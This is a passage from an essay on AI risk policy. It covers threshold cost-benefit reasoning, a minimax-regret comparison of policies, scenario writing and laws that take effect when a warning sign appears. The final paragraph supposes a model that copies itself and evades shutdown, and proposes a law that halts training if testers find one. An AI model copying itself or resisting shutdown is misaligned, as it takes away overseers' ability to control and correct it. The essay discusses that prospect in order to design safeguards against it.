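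Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a survey median is not a measurement, and that a government that cites "10%" should explain to the public where the number came from. But advice against restrictions also depends on a view of how large the risk is, and leaving that view unstated makes it harder to criticise. A government can use rough probabilities to compare policies without treating those probabilities as facts.

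### Acting without an agreed number

People often need to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss from a disaster multiplied by the chance of disaster and by the share of that chance it removes. For example, a testing rule might remove a tenth of the risk. A cautiously low figure for the loss from a catastrophe is $16 trillion, one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. If the rule costs $16 billion, it is worth having when the risk is above 1%, so the two groups of 2023, one at 20% and the other at 0.12%, would disagree. If it costs $1.6 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, and both groups should support it. Some of the sceptics recognised this, including one who wrote that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

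This calculation is less useful if people also disagree about whether the rule would work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing studies of catastrophic risk are hard to use for ranking precautions or setting such thresholds, because both the scenarios and the numbers in them are in dispute. Another approach is to look for a policy that is never disastrously wrong. The losses in this example are invented:

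| Policy | Loss if the danger is small | Loss if the danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Require testing and prepare to halt development | 5 | 40 |
| Stop development now | 50 | 10 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have. Doing nothing has a regret of 90 if the danger is large, and stopping has a regret of 50 if it is small. Testing has a regret of 5 or 30, depending on the danger, so it has the smallest worst-case regret. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely a large danger is, but it still depends on the losses. If testing worked badly and its loss under a large danger were 80, its regret would be 70, and stopping would have the smallest worst-case regret. People would then be arguing about how well testing works, which researchers can study.

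Both methods can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might stop them. A separate group, working like insurance underwriters, then estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers from describing only what seems probable. The estimates would still be judgements, but they would cover more possibilities than forecasts based only on past disasters.

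Governments can also agree in advance how to respond if a particular sign appears. A law could require companies to halt large training runs if independent testers find a model that copies itself and evades shutdown. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever do this gives up little by voting for the law, and a worried person gets protection if one does. The law would have to name the testers and guarantee their access to unreleased models, because otherwise a company could avoid the halt by not testing for this behaviour.
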